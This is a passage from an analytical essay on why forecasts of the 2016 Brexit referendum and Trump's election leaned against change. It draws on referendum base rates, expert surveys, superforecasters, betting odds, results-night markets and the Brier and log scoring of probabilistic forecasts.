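Fisher and Renwick then compared results with the average of the final polls in 99 referendums. The status quo did 3.3 points better than its polls on average. That figure included 19 referendums in which the polls missed by more than 10 points, some by more than 20. Without those, the average fell to 1.5 points, and in the 20 referendums where the polls put support for change between 45% and 55%, it was 1.7.

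An average of 1.7 points doesn't mean that change needs to poll 51.7% to win. In those 20 close votes, the status quo beat its polls 14 times and fell short of them six times. Change won all five votes in which it polled between 49.1% and 52.3%, but lost three of the five just above that range. It passed in 12 of the 16 votes in which it polled between 50% and 60%, counting one in Slovenia at 49.8%, and won a majority in a thirteenth, in Hungary, that did not pass. Fisher and Renwick warned that if Leave led the final polls, a late swing "cannot be relied on to save the day for Remain".

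They also found 21 referendums in which the prime minister opposed the change. Only one had passed, Malta's 2011 vote to allow divorce.

### Choosing the reference class

A forecaster could have drawn very different base rates for Leave from this one set of referendums. The table shows the share of past referendums in each group in which the side for change won, counted from Fisher and Renwick's figures.

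| Reference class | Change won | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 268 national votes, by majority | 186 | 69% |
| All 268 national votes, passed | 106 | 40% |
| Votes not forced by petition, passed | about 83 of 159 | 52% |
| Referendums in the UK | 6 of 13 | 46% |
| Change between 48% and 52% in the final polls | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Change between 40% and 50% in the final polls | 2 of 19 | 11% |
| Prime minister opposed to change | 1 of 21 | 5% |

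The Brexit vote had no turnout threshold, so the majority figure of 69% fits its rules better than the 40%. But governments mostly hold referendums on changes they want, and Cameron was campaigning against this one. The 5% group matches Brexit on that point. That group and the polls are not separate evidence, however, because voters had been hearing Cameron's advice for months and 49% of them still told pollsters they would vote Leave.

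The groups of past referendums chosen by poll numbers use the most relevant information, but they are tiny. Changing the polling range from 48–52% to 40–50% lowers Leave's estimated chance of winning from one in two to one in nine.

A single coding decision can change the average swing. In the Greek referendum of 2015, voters rejected the terms of an international bailout, and Fisher and Renwick counted acceptance as the change. A reader commented that rejection was the real break with the status quo, since it came close to leaving the euro. Coding it that way turns a 9.3-point swing to the status quo into a 9.3-point swing against it, and lowers the average swing to the status quo in the 20 close votes from 1.7 points to 0.8.

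Assuming a swing towards the status quo of 3.3 points instead of 1.5 would have raised Remain's chance on the eve of the vote from 64% to about 76%, and assuming 0.8 would have lowered it to about 59%. A separate count by Fisher and Renwick of ten British referendums gave a swing of 2.25 points, which would have put Remain's chance at about 69%.

The range around the forecast also depends on the reference class. *Election Forecasting* (Fisher, 2017), a talk at the University of Warwick, reports that the final polls in past referendums missed by 6.7 points on average, but by only 2.8 in the 15 votes that had at least five late polls. The Brexit referendum had plenty of late polls, so the second figure looks like the better match. It implies a standard deviation of about 3.5 points rather than 5.1. With a forecast of 52%, that would have given Remain a 72% chance, so the more careful choice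 of reference class would have made the forecast worse, because Leave won.

Others used the historical pattern more crudely. A user of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, reduced Leave's 48% by 11.6%, the average fall in an earlier study, to get 42.5%, and gave Leave roughly a 10% chance of winning. Matt Singh of Number Cruncher Politics estimated that change had to lead by more than four points to win, the New Statesman reported. Fisher and Renwick's list has four referendums in which change won with a smaller lead or from behind.

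Peter Kellner, the former YouGov president, made the fullest case for a late swing to the status quo. *Don't celebrate too soon, Brexiters* (Kellner, 2016) described such swings in six British referendums between 1975 and 2014. The one exception was the Scottish devolution vote of 1997, which he explained as the ratification of an existing consensus. He thought that people first use polls to protest and then worry about the risks, while those who ignore politics until the last few days play safe.

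But Kellner's examples mostly show opinion moving during the campaign, which the final polls would already have picked up. In two of his six cases, the 1975 vote on Europe and the 1979 vote in Scotland, the status quo did slightly worse than in the last polls he cites. This mattered in June 2016 because a forecaster with polls from the final days needed to know only what would happen after those polls.

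### Whether the swing happened

Singh's own model, described in Number Cruncher Politics' *FAQ*, had three steps. It averaged the polls, estimated true opinion by allowing for the polls' likely accuracy, and projected how opinion would move before the vote. On the morning of the referendum, the polling average in Number Cruncher Politics (2016) had Remain ahead by 46% to 44%, which gave Remain 51.1% excluding undecided voters. The second step raised that share to 52% and the third to almost 53%, give or take 8 points. Leave's chance of winning was 25%, but would have been about 39% without the two corrections.

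After the vote, Singh defended the third step and blamed the second. According to Number Cruncher Politics' *Referendum reflection*, Remain had gained ground in the final 10 days, and two polls taken on polling day found a further gain of 1 to 2 points. But his polling average had started from the wrong level, overstating Remain by 3.3 points.

Part of the gain in those 10 days came from pollsters changing their methods, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. There is better support for a small swing at the end. The British Election Study questioned the same people before and after the vote, and Fisher and Renwick's 2018 analysis of their answers found a late movement to Remain of about one point. People still undecided in the final fortnight who then voted split 53–47 for Remain, well short of the three-to-one split that ORB had assumed.

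Fisher and Renwick also tested the psychological explanation. Voters who said they didn't know what leaving would do were more likely to back Remain than voters who thought leaving would change little. The sample came from an online panel, whose members tend to follow politics closely and may change their minds less than other people.

The historical figure of 1.5 points combined late shifts among voters with errors that were in the polls from the start, and the final polls can't separate the two. In Fisher's updated list, Leave averaged 48.4% in the last polls and got 51.9%, so the polls fell short of its result by 3.5 points. If voters moved about one point towards Remain at the end, the polls must have underestimated support for Leave at the time by about 4.5 points. The swing that campaigners had counted on did happen, but it was much too small to offset the polling error.

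Singh soon offered an explanation for the wrong level. In Bloomberg View's *The 2.8 Million Non-Voters Who Delivered Brexit*, he noted that 2.8 million more people voted in the referendum than in the 2015 general election. Across local areas outside Scotland, he found that each extra vote went with almost one extra vote for Leave. His forecast had implied 16.2 million votes for Remain and 14.5 million for Leave among people who voted in 2015. When he reweighted the same samples to the actual turnout, he got 16.1 million and 17.4 million, matching the result.

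Matching a result is less impressive when it relies on turnout figures that became available only after the vote. Area data also can't show how individuals voted. A survey of individuals by the research organisation NatCen supports a weaker version of the argument. What UK Thinks' *New research shows Leave were better at getting their vote out* reports that 60% of the people who skipped the 2015 election but voted in the referendum chose Leave. If the 2.8 million had split that way, Leave would have gained about 560,000 votes on Remain, a third of the 1.7 million it needed. The rest would have to come from Remain supporters staying at home, and NatCen did find that more Remain than Leave supporters did so.

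### Qvortrup's model without polls

Matt Qvortrup, then a political scientist at Coventry University, avoided the problem of the polls by not using them. In an article for the London School of Economics, Qvortrup took all 49 referendums on European matters since 1972 and fitted this formula:

Remain % = 52 + 1.9 × economic growth + 1.9 × inflation − 0.8 × years in office

Qvortrup suggests that voters give a government the benefit of the doubt when the economy is doing well and tire of it as the years pass. Oddly, higher inflation helps the government in his formula, which he explains by treating inflation as another sign of a busy economy. The formula predicted 51.8% for Remain.

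Cameron had been in office for six years, which lowers the formula's Remain share to 47.2%. Growth and inflation had to add the other 4.6 points, so together they must have come to about 2.4%. If they had come to 1.4%, the formula would have forecast a narrow Leave win.

An earlier version, *Referendums on Membership and European Integration 1972–2015* (Qvortrup, 2016), analysed 43 referendums and did conclude that Leave would win. It found that emotive wording on the ballot paper was associated with more votes for integration, and high turnout with fewer. Neither was statistically significant in the version with 49 referendums.

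Qvortrup can fairly claim to have predicted the result in print, and the finding about turnout fits what Singh later found, although most people had expected a high turnout to help Remain. But the model's prediction changed when Qvortrup added six referendums, so it isn't much use for forecasting a race this close. Models that didn't use polls did badly overall. In the final combined forecast, they put Remain on 55.6%, further from the result than any other method.

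### Referendum forecasting since Brexit

Support for change has also fallen short of the polls in later referendums. In December 2016, Italians voted on changes to their constitution. Support averaged 47.3% in the final polls, but only 40.9% of voters backed the changes. In Ireland in 2024, two constitutional amendments, on the family and on care, led comfortably enough in polls a week before the vote that newspapers predicted they would pass, but voters rejected both overwhelmingly.

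Quinlan, Lewis-Beck and Qvortrup (2025), in *Forecasting Referendums*, modelled the Yes vote in 42 Irish referendums between 1968 and 2024, using economic growth six months earlier, the main governing party's last election result, cross-party support, and whether the proposal changed the electoral rules. Each extra percentage point of growth was associated with 2.9 more points for Yes, and the Yes vote was 19 points lower for proposals to change the electoral rules. Fisher and Renwick had also found that voters resist political reform more than EU proposals.

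When each referendum was left out in turn and predicted by fitting the model to the other 41, the model got 79% of the results right, with an average error of 9.4 points in the Yes share. A real forecaster would have only earlier referendums to work from. When the model was restricted in that way for each referendum since 1992, it got 68% right. The average error was 11.1 points, and the largest was 57.6.

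Quinlan and colleagues compare the 68% with a coin toss, but always predicting Yes would have been right 74% of the time, because Irish voters passed 31 of the 42 proposals. The model also has special terms for the 1970s and the 1998 Good Friday Agreement vote, when support was unusually high. A forecaster can't know in advance which decade will need such a term.

It did at least as well as polls taken one or two months before the vote, which missed by more than 13 points on average in the 21 referendums that had them. That may make it useful at the start of a campaign. It would have been little help with Brexit. If Qvortrup's forecast of 51.8% for Remain had a typical error of 9.4 points, Remain's chance of winning would have been only about 56%.

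Another approach is to measure opinion more often. *The dynamics of public opinion in direct democracy campaigns* (2025) uses a fresh sample of voters every day to compare how opinion forms in different campaigns. Daily samples can detect a late swing as it happens, so no one has to infer it from the gap between the last polls and the result. They would not have revealed the larger problem in 2016, because a poll that includes too few Leave voters every day still underestimates support for Leave, even if it tracks changes in that support correctly.

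## What experts, tournament forecasters and betting markets expected

Academics, journalists, volunteer forecasters and gamblers saw the same polls as the modellers and could weigh them against anything else they knew. On Brexit, most of them were more confident that Remain would win than the polls justified.

### The expert survey

In late May 2016, Britain's Political Studies Association invited 2,301 academics, journalists and pollsters to forecast the referendum. By 2 June, 596 had replied, 496 of them academics. *Expert Predictions of the 2016 EU referendum* (Jennings and Fisher, 2016) reports that 87% thought Remain was more likely to win, 5% thought Leave was more likely and 8% thought the chances were equal. Of the 33 journalists, all but one of those who answered the question picked Remain. On average, though, respondents put the probability of a Leave vote at 38%.

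The two figures are compatible. If 100 experts each give Leave a 38% chance, all 100 will name Remain as the likelier winner. The 87% is the share of experts who thought Remain was the favourite, and it would be the same whether each of them put Remain's chance at 51% or 99%. Anyone who read it as Remain's chance of winning would have put Leave's chance at 13% instead of 38%.

The way people pick numbers made the headcount even more lopsided. Many more respondents put Leave just below 50% than just above it, and Jennings and Fisher suggest that people are more certain which side of 50% to choose than how far from it to go. A respondent who said 48% had hardly any view either way, but still counts in full towards the 87%.

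The experts' vote share forecasts implied more confidence in Remain than their probabilities did. On average they expected Remain to win by 55% to 45%. A single forecaster who expected that result and still gave Leave a 38% chance would have to think that a typical error on Remain's share was about 16 points. Fisher and Renwick's model, which had a typical error of about 6 points at the time, would have given Leave a one-in-five chance based on the same 55%. Neither the experts' vote shares nor their probabilities are reliable to the nearest point, since many respondents gave vote shares in multiples of five and one described the answers as "pure guesswork". The experts also expected a turnout of 61%, but it was 72%.

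Jennings and Fisher thought the experts might have learned caution from the 2015 general election, when the same survey predicted a hung parliament and the Conservatives won a majority. Bettors had seen the same polls, but during the survey the odds put Leave at 26% or lower. Fisher, Hanretty and Jennings (2017) wrote in *Expert Predictions of the 2017 General Election* that the 38% chance the experts gave Leave meant the result "did not come as a complete surprise". That was fair, though the result was more of a surprise to readers who remembered only that the experts had picked Remain.

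### The superforecasters

Philip Tetlock's forecasting organisation covered the referendum through its superforecasters, who were picked for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, and its public site, Good Judgment Open. In early June, three political scientists writing for Good Authority (2016) compared the superforecasters with other sources. The superforecasters gave Leave an 11% chance, the lowest in the comparison. Betfair and the bookmaker Ladbrokes put it just above 25%, a forecasting model put it at 28%, and the political scientists in the expert survey put it just under 40%.

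The superforecasters later moved towards Leave, but never put it above about 40% and had it at 24% on polling day, according to the Twitter figures tracked in Western Independent's *Not so Superforecasting* (2016). The 1,740 members of the public who forecast on Good Judgment Open's *Will a majority of voters in Britain's upcoming referendum elect to remain* (2016) finished with Leave at 25%. The superforecasters' final estimate was therefore almost the same as the open crowd's, and close to the bookmakers'.

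The volunteers in Fisher and Shorrocks's combined forecast, who included Good Judgment forecasters, hardly reacted to the campaign. They gave Remain a 76% chance on 24 May, a low of 71% on 18 June and 74% on the eve of the vote. Between 24 May and 18 June, the proportion of recent polls with Remain ahead fell from 73% to 46%. Ignoring the polls is sensible when they are only fluctuating randomly, but every firm had found a substantial swing to Leave since mid-May.

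In July, Good Judgment Open asked its forecasters what Remain's true chance had been. The crowd's answer, in *What did you learn from the outcome of Britain's referendum* (2016), was 80%, five points higher than its last forecast before Remain lost. One result shouldn't change an estimate much, but it is hard to see why a Leave victory would raise the estimate for Remain. The question wasn't scored, so the people who answered may have been unusual. If they were typical, the crowd did not think it had been too confident.

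A Financial Times journalist told Tetlock that the Brexit miss made the superforecasters' success on Scotland in 2014 look like luck. Tetlock replied that this would be plausible if they had forecast only those two votes, but that they had a much longer record of beating both chance and individual specialists. That is a fair defence of the method, but the superforecasters may still have misjudged the Brexit referendum.

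The superforecasters also failed to foresee Trump's win, according to InsideHook's *The Science of Making Predictions in the Era of Trump and Brexit* (2017), which does not give their probability. Tetlock told an audience at Davos in January 2017 that forecasters were "sort of groping in the dark".

### Betting odds against the polls

Most bookmakers' odds on polling day implied about an 86% chance that Remain would win. The Press and Journal reported that they offered about 1/10 on Remain and 11/2 on Leave. At 1/10, a £10 bet wins £1, so it breaks even if Remain wins 10 times in 11, or 91% of the time. At 11/2, a £2 bet wins £11, so it breaks even if Leave wins 2 times in 13, or 15% of the time. The two add up to 106% because the odds include the bookmaker's 6% margin, and scaling them down to add up to 100% gives the 86% for Remain.

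Fisher and Shorrocks did this for the major bookmakers throughout the campaign, using the method in Elections Etc's *Combined Forecast method* (2016). The 24 May figures below come from Elections Etc's *EU referendum combined forecast update* (2016), those for the four June dates up to the 18th from Fisher's *What is going on in the EU referendum* (2016), and the last row from Fisher and Shorrocks. The final column comes from bets the bookmakers also took on ranges of the vote share.

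| Date in 2016 | Recent polls with Remain ahead | Remain's chance in the betting | Remain's share in the polls | Remain's share in the betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | 72.7% | 80.2% | 53.7% | 54.3% |
| 1 June | 63.6% | 73.7% | 51.4% | 54.1% |
| 8 June | 59.1% | 72.0% | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| 14 June | 45.7% | 60.7% | 49.6% | 51.5% |
| 18 June | 46.0% | 66.5% | 48.5% | 52.0% |
| 22 June | 55.6% | 76.7% | 50.6% | 53.5% |

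The first two columns of percentages are not directly comparable, because the polls column would read 100% if Remain led every poll by just half a point. The two vote-share columns can be compared directly, and there the odds figure fell and rose again with the polls figure but stayed above it, by 0.6 points in late May and by 1.9 to 3.5 points in June.

The gap between the polls and the betting odds was widest on 18 June. The polls then had Leave ahead, but the odds had turned back towards Remain after Leave's chance peaked at 41% on 16 June. Sterling recovered at the same time. The Herald reported that the pound fell from $1.45 to $1.41 between 7 and 14 June and then rallied to $1.48, although the polls still showed a close race.

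On 22 June, bettors expected Remain to get 53.5% of the vote and gave it a 76.7% chance of winning, which together imply that they allowed for a typical error of 4.8 points. The same calculation for 18 June gives 4.7 points. Until the eve of the vote, bettors therefore allowed for about as much error as the best historical model, Fisher and Renwick's final model (about 5 points), but their estimate of Remain's most likely share was too high.

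That changed on polling day, when the chance of Remain implied by the odds rose from 76% to 88% before voting ended. The Press and Journal mistook the 88% for the share of "punters" backing Remain, but The Independent's *EU Referendum* (2016) reported that individual bets on Leave far outnumbered bets on Remain. Readers could make the reverse mistake with the expert survey by reading a share as a probability.

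When the polls closed at 10pm, Leave's chance of winning was about 10% in the betting markets. YouGov's poll two minutes later had Remain ahead by 51.6% to 48.4%. A 51.6% share implies a 90% chance of winning only if the typical polling error is about 1.3 points. In the previous six general elections, British polls from the final week had typically missed the Conservative share by twice that. With a typical error of 2.7 points, Leave's chance would have been 27%.

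The miss troubled a magazine writer who had hoped betting markets would do best when polls were likely to fail (Reason, 2016). The HuffPost polling average had Remain ahead by only half a point, which was closer to the result than the betting odds were.

### Referendum night

The count allowed a cleaner test of the markets, because for a few hours the only news that mattered was the results from 382 areas, which arrived one at a time. Auld and Linton (2017), in *The behaviour of betting and currency markets*, followed the prices of pound futures and of a Betfair contract that paid £1 if Leave won. A Betfair price of 10p meant roughly a 10% chance of Leave winning. Customers traded £51 million on that contract and the matching Remain contract between 10pm and 5am. Auld and Linton estimated that the pound would be worth about $1.50 if Remain won and $1.345 if Leave did, so a futures price of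 $1.42 meant about an even chance.

They compared these prices with what a careful observer could have worked out from the results. On 7 June the political scientist Chris Hanretty had published the Leave share he expected in almost every area. An observer could adjust those figures to fit YouGov's national figure of 48.4% for Leave and check each result against them. By 1:17am ten areas had reported, and Leave had beaten the adjusted figures in eight. The average surprise was 3.2 points in Leave's favour.

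Leave's better-than-expected results in those ten areas could mean either that the areas were unusual, in which case the other 372 should vote as expected, or that the national polls were wrong, in which case every area should shift towards Leave. To weigh these explanations, Auld and Linton used a correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in local surprises that comes from a shared national error. In past general elections the national error was typically 2.7 points and the local error 4.2. Squared before rounding, these are 7.1 and 17.5, so ρ = 7.1 ÷ (7.1 + 17.5), or 0.29.

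In a simplified version in which every area is equally uncertain, the expected shift in the areas still to report is:

shift = average surprise × ρm ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of areas that have reported. If ten areas have reported with an average surprise of 3.2 points and ρ is 0.29, the shift is 2.6 points, which puts Leave ahead by raising it from 48.4% to 51%. If ρ is 0.01, the shift is 0.3 points and Remain is still ahead.

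Auld and Linton's full model gave Leave a 95% chance at 1:44am, after 15 results, and 99% at 2:03am. The BBC didn't call the result until 4:39am. In their 2017 paper, they reported that the betting market moved about an hour ahead of the currency market, so trading one against the other would have made a nearly riskless profit. They published a correction in 2023, and in Auld's corrected account both markets lagged behind the results by about three hours. The model reproduces prices that slow only with a ρ between zero and 0.01, which means traders behaved as if a surprise in one town was almost no guide to the result in the next, much as some American modellers had treated the states as independent.

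Auld calls this irrational and concludes that bettors and investors "could not believe" that the UK was voting to leave. The delay looks real, because the model still reached 95% by 2:05am when Auld and Linton lowered ρ to 0.18, which they thought unrealistically low. Auld's explanation is less certain. Auld and Linton built the model afterwards, and a trader at 1am had no proof that Hanretty's local estimates were sound. If those estimates were too low for Leave in the first few areas, the early surprises were weak evidence. That would justify waiting for a few dozen results from different kinds of places, which were in soon after 2am, but not waiting until after 4am.

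### Trump's nomination

According to Fisher's 2017 talk, the prediction market PredictIt gave Clinton an 81% chance of winning the US presidential election, and the aggregator PredictWise gave her 89%. Both figures fell between FiveThirtyEight's forecast and those of the most confident models. Nothing in those prices suggests that bettors knew something about Trump's support that pollsters didn't.

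The Republican nomination is the better example of judgement going wrong, because forecasters dismissed Trump while he led the polls. In August 2015, Silver put his chance at 2%. He listed six hurdles to the nomination and gave Trump about an even chance at each, rather than using a statistical model. Multiplying six probabilities of 0.5 gives 1.6%, but this calculation is valid only if the hurdles are independent. A candidate who unexpectedly clears the first two or three probably has more support than the doubters thought, which makes him more likely to clear the rest.

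The scepticism had a respectable theory behind it. In *The Party Decides* (2008), the political scientists Marty Cohen, David Karol, Hans Noel and John Zaller argued that officeholders, donors and activists usually settle on a candidate before anyone votes, largely through endorsements, and that primary voters tend to follow. Republican leaders plainly didn't want Trump. But the theory rested on few cases, because each party has at most one contested nomination every four years, and it offered little guidance on what would happen if party leaders failed to agree on an alternative.

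Silver explained the mistake in a Harvard interview, *Statistician Nate Silver says conventional wisdom, not data, killed 2016 election forecasts* (Pazzanese, 2017). FiveThirtyEight had no model for the primaries and was "kind of winging it". Its staff had become attached to the narrative that the Republican establishment always gets its way, and had ignored polls that correctly showed Trump leading. Silver thought it was reasonable to doubt Trump in June 2015, when he had just entered the race, but that the same doubts showed a failure to update by November, after Trump had dominated the news for months and survived several controversies.

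This account suits Silver, who was defending statistical models and whose general election model did better than its rivals. It is still persuasive, because he leaned heavily against Trump when he relied on judgement and much less when he used a model whose rules for handling polls didn't depend on how plausible a President Trump seemed.

### Why the forecasts leaned against change

Part of the lean towards Remain was a sensible use of base rates. Fisher and Renwick had allowed for a final swing of about 1.5 points to the status quo. The polls had Remain on 50.6%, which gives it a 55% chance of winning, assuming the bettors' own typical error of 4.8 points. Adding the 1.5 points raises that to 67%. The odds on 22 June put it at 77%, so by this rough estimate the record of past referendums accounts for about half of the gap between the polls and the bettors. It can't explain the polling-day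 rise, because that record didn't change during the day.

News about turnout might explain some of that rise. There were reports of heavy voting during the day, and YouGov had suggested that high turnout would hurt Leave, so bettors who believed this had a reason to back Remain. But the reports conflicted, even within a single newspaper, and Auld and Linton estimated only a modest link of −0.36 between turnout and the anti-EU vote in the 2015 general election.

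Many critics blamed the misses on social distance from Leave and Trump voters. Western Independent suggested that most superforecasters were probably American and took their view of Britain from the London media. Silver made a similar point about newsrooms in Washington, Boston and New York, where people tended to read mixed polling as good news for Clinton. He added that the public had been less confident than the media.

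The British figures fit that last remark. At the start of June, among people who named a likely winner, about 95% of the experts picked Remain, compared with 68% of the public. But better information alone could explain this difference. Remain led most polls then, so nearly everyone who followed the polls would name it as the favourite, whoever their neighbours were. The probabilities in the expert survey are a better test, and they count against the theory. Academics, who were unlike most Leave supporters, gave Leave a 38% chance, compared with 33% from pollsters and 32% from journalists. However, the gaps are small, as are the samples of pollsters and journalists, so the survey is inconclusive.

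Matthew Shaddick, head of political betting at Ladbrokes, told The Independent that wishful thinking explained why the betting markets missed Brexit. The richest people mostly supported Remain, he said, and there may not have been enough dispassionate bettors to correct them. About three-quarters of the £40 million staked was on Remain, while most individual bets were on Leave. Odds depend on the amount staked rather than the number of bettors, so one first-time customer in central London who bet £100,000 on Remain moved them as much as 10,000 people betting £10 each.

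The three-quarters share of money on Remain is weaker evidence of wishful thinking than it sounds. With Remain at 75%, a bookmaker who wants to pay out the same amount whichever side wins needs three times as much money on Remain as on Leave, because each pound on the favourite pays out less. Money would split that way at those odds even if every bettor were rational. Showing wishful thinking would require comparing bettors' own votes with their bets, and neither Shaddick nor commentary such as strategy+business' *How the Smart Money Got the Brexit Vote Wrong* had that comparison. Shaddick's suspicion still deserves some credit because he told The Independent before the vote that the betting was overconfident about Remain.

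There is more evidence that forecasters copied one another. Jennings and Fisher warned before the referendum that agreement among experts might be only groupthink, and that polls influence what pundits predict. The survey's organisers repeated the warning in 2017, when the experts on average expected a Conservative majority of 92 seats and the party lost its majority. That miss, and the one in 2015, had nothing to do with favouring the status quo. In all three years the experts relied on the polls and on one another, so copying explains shared mistakes in general. It biased forecasts against change in 2016 because the experts happened to share the expectation that Remain would win.

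Copying between markets is harder to spot, because prices look like independent evidence. On the eve of the vote, Fisher and Shorrocks wrote that the odds might move sharply on polling day if bettors were following the financial markets. The bookmakers' odds also "made it easier for investors to believe in a Remain vote", according to a comment in International Adviser after the vote. If a large bet shortens the odds on Remain, currency traders who watch the odds buy pounds, and bettors who watch the pound then back Remain again. Each group treats the other's price as new information, although nobody has learned anything about how people are voting.

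A Ladbrokes spokesman told reporters that big bets on Remain kept arriving all through polling day, according to a story carried by Lincoln Daily News. The pound and the odds of Remain had also risen together since the middle of June. This pattern is consistent with a feedback loop between the two markets, but also with both reacting separately to the same polls and news. The best reason to suspect a loop is that both markets still favoured Remain for hours after the results had turned against it. A loop doesn't explain the volunteer forecasters' estimates, which barely moved while the odds swung by 20 points.

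People trusted the odds because of two recent successes. *Betting odds*, from the Centre on Constitutional Change, noted that during the 2014 Scottish referendum the odds had always made a vote for independence unlikely, even when the polls looked uncertain. In 2015 the odds had given the Conservatives an 80% chance of being the largest party when the polls showed a tie. But Scotland stayed in the UK and the Conservative prime minister stayed in office. Anyone who had bet on the status quo both times would have matched the bookmakers' record, so neither success showed whether the odds would be useful when voters chose change.

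## What one surprising result can say about a forecast

Betting odds gained their reputation from two votes for the status quo, and most forecasts lost theirs after Brexit and Trump's election, which were both votes for change. On the morning of the US election, Quanta Magazine (2016) asked whether the result would discredit or vindicate the popular forecasting models. Trump's win did discredit the models that had called Clinton nearly certain to win, but it is much weaker evidence about which of the others was best.

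### Calibration, resolution and two scores

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Calibration alone is a weak standard because, as *Expert Political Judgment* points out, a forecaster who never takes a side can be perfectly calibrated. In a country where two parties win equally often, someone who says 50% before every election is calibrated but unhelpful. Such a forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to separate events that will probably happen from events that probably won't.

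The Brier score rewards both qualities:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ(f − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The sign Σ means adding up over all the forecasts. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1. With many forecasts, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + b(1 − b)

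Here b is the base rate, the frequency of the event across all the forecasts. The forecasts are grouped by the probability they gave. The calibration error is the squared gap between each group's probability and how often the event happened in that group, averaged over all the forecasts. Resolution is the same average, but using the gap between each group's frequency and b. The last part depends only on the questions, so no forecaster can improve it.

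Suppose each party wins half of 100 races. A forecaster who gives each party a 50% chance in every race has no calibration error and no resolution, and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A second forecaster gives one party a 90% chance in half the races and a 10% chance in the rest, and 90% of the favourites win. This forecaster is also calibrated, but has a resolution of 0.16 and so scores 0.09. A third picks the same favourites but gives each a 99% chance. The overconfidence adds only 0.008, for a score of 0.098.

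The log score punishes overconfidence harder:

log score = −log₂(probability given to what happened)

The logarithmic score is measured in bits, and lower is again better. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome a 50% chance scores 1 bit, one who gave it 25% scores 2, and one who gave it 1% scores 6.6. In the 100 races, the forecaster who said 90% averages 0.47 bits and the one who said 99% averages 0.68. Anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite score, so BuzzFeed News treated every 0% in the 2016 state forecasts as 0.01%.

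Forecasters can't expect to improve either score by announcing a probability they don't believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but announces q, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. An honest forecaster therefore expects a score of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for someone who believed Trump had a 29% chance and 0.02 for someone who believed he had a 2% chance.

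### Scoring Trump's win

The table scores the national forecasts only on who would become president. The last column shows FiveThirtyEight's probability of a Trump win divided by each other forecast's.

| Forecast | Trump's chance | Brier score | Brier score if Clinton had won | Log score (bits) | FiveThirtyEight's probability ÷ this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
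| FiveThirtyEight | 29% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 1.8 | 1 |
| The New York Times | 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Daily Kos | 8% | 0.85 | 0.01 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| HuffPost (rounded) | 2% | 0.96 | under 0.01 | 5.6 | 14.5 |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 1% | 0.98 | under 0.01 | 6.6 | 29 |

Every forecast that made Clinton the favourite did worse than a coin toss, as any forecast does when its favourite loses. That doesn't make tossing a coin a good way to forecast elections.

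The last column is a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a result favours one forecast over another. Someone who thought FiveThirtyEight and HuffPost equally credible before the vote should afterwards think FiveThirtyEight 14.5 times as credible. If they also thought The New York Times equally credible, they should now favour FiveThirtyEight over it by less than two to one, about as much evidence as a single coin toss gives. Gelman makes the same comparison in *Why forecast an election that's too close to call?*, calling Trump's win "just one roll of the dice" as a test of a 30% forecast against a 15% one.

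If Clinton had won, the result would have favored HuffPost's forecast over FiveThirtyEight's by only 1.4 to 1 (0.98 ÷ 0.71). A single result can strongly discredit a near-certain forecast but can do little to confirm it.

The ratio also depends on which of a forecaster's numbers we use. Novak's *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times* put the odds favouring FiveThirtyEight over Princeton at 18 to 1, using 18% for Trump instead of FiveThirtyEight's final 29%. The final figure raises the odds to 29 to 1. But Wang's own post on election morning gave Clinton 93%, and using the remaining 7% for Trump lowers the odds to about 4 to 1.

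### How many elections it would take

Likelihood ratios from separate elections multiply, so evidence builds up. Suppose the favourite's true chance is 70% every time, and one forecaster says so while a rival always says 90%. Each win for the favourite moves the odds towards the rival by a factor of 9 ÷ 7, and each loss moves them towards the first forecaster by a factor of 3, which is 30% ÷ 10%. Over 20 presidential elections, which take 80 years, the expected six upsets would favour the first forecaster by 3⁶ × (7 ÷ 9)¹⁴, or about 22 to 1.

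The wait depends heavily on how wrong the rival is:

| What the rival always says | Elections needed for odds of about 20 to 1 | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 144 |
| 80% | 106 | 424 |
| 90% | 20 | 80 |
| 98% | 5 | 20 |

These are averages, and actual results can vary by chance. Twenty such elections have about a one-in-four chance of producing four upsets or fewer. With exactly four, the odds against the rival who says 90% would be only about 1.5 to 1.

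Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how many elections must pass before a skilled forecaster has a 95% chance of having called more winners than a pundit who guesses at random. They assumed that skill never changes and that elections are independent, and both assumptions reduce the number of elections needed. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time, as FiveThirtyEight was from 2008 to 2020, needs 24 elections, or 96 years, and one who is right 55% of the time needs 559 elections. After one election, the more accurate forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the pundit, a 12.5% chance of being behind and a 50% chance of being level.

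They also imagined a forecaster who knows the true chance is 89% and always says so. This forecaster would need 100 years to beat a rival who always says 70%, and 2,588 years to beat one who always says 85%.

Gelman objected, in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), that counting only winners discards most of the evidence. The 1984 election was not a toss-up, so a model that closely predicted the margin of Reagan's landslide deserves more credit than one that only picked him to win. But he agreed that the data will never be enough to rank the reasonable forecasts. Berry (2024), in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, argued that several statistical methods can evaluate forecasts much faster, and that forecasts that have lasted through many election cycles are probably informative. Lasting that long is weaker evidence than it sounds,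 because forecasters who miss badly have reason to stop, and some of those who remain will have been lucky.

The size of polling errors can distinguish between two forecasts in far fewer elections than the winners can. The New York Times's probability implied a typical error of about 2.1 points on the lead, and FiveThirtyEight's implied 4. If 4 points is right and every race looks like the one in 2016, it would take about 47 elections to favour FiveThirtyEight's forecast by 20 to 1 from the winners alone, because each result fits one forecast only slightly better than the other. Measuring how far the polls missed each time would reduce that to about five elections. A miss of 1 point favours the forecast with the smaller typical error by 1.8 to 1, a miss of 6 points favours the other by 10 to 1, and a miss of 3 points, roughly the one in 2016, hardly favours either.

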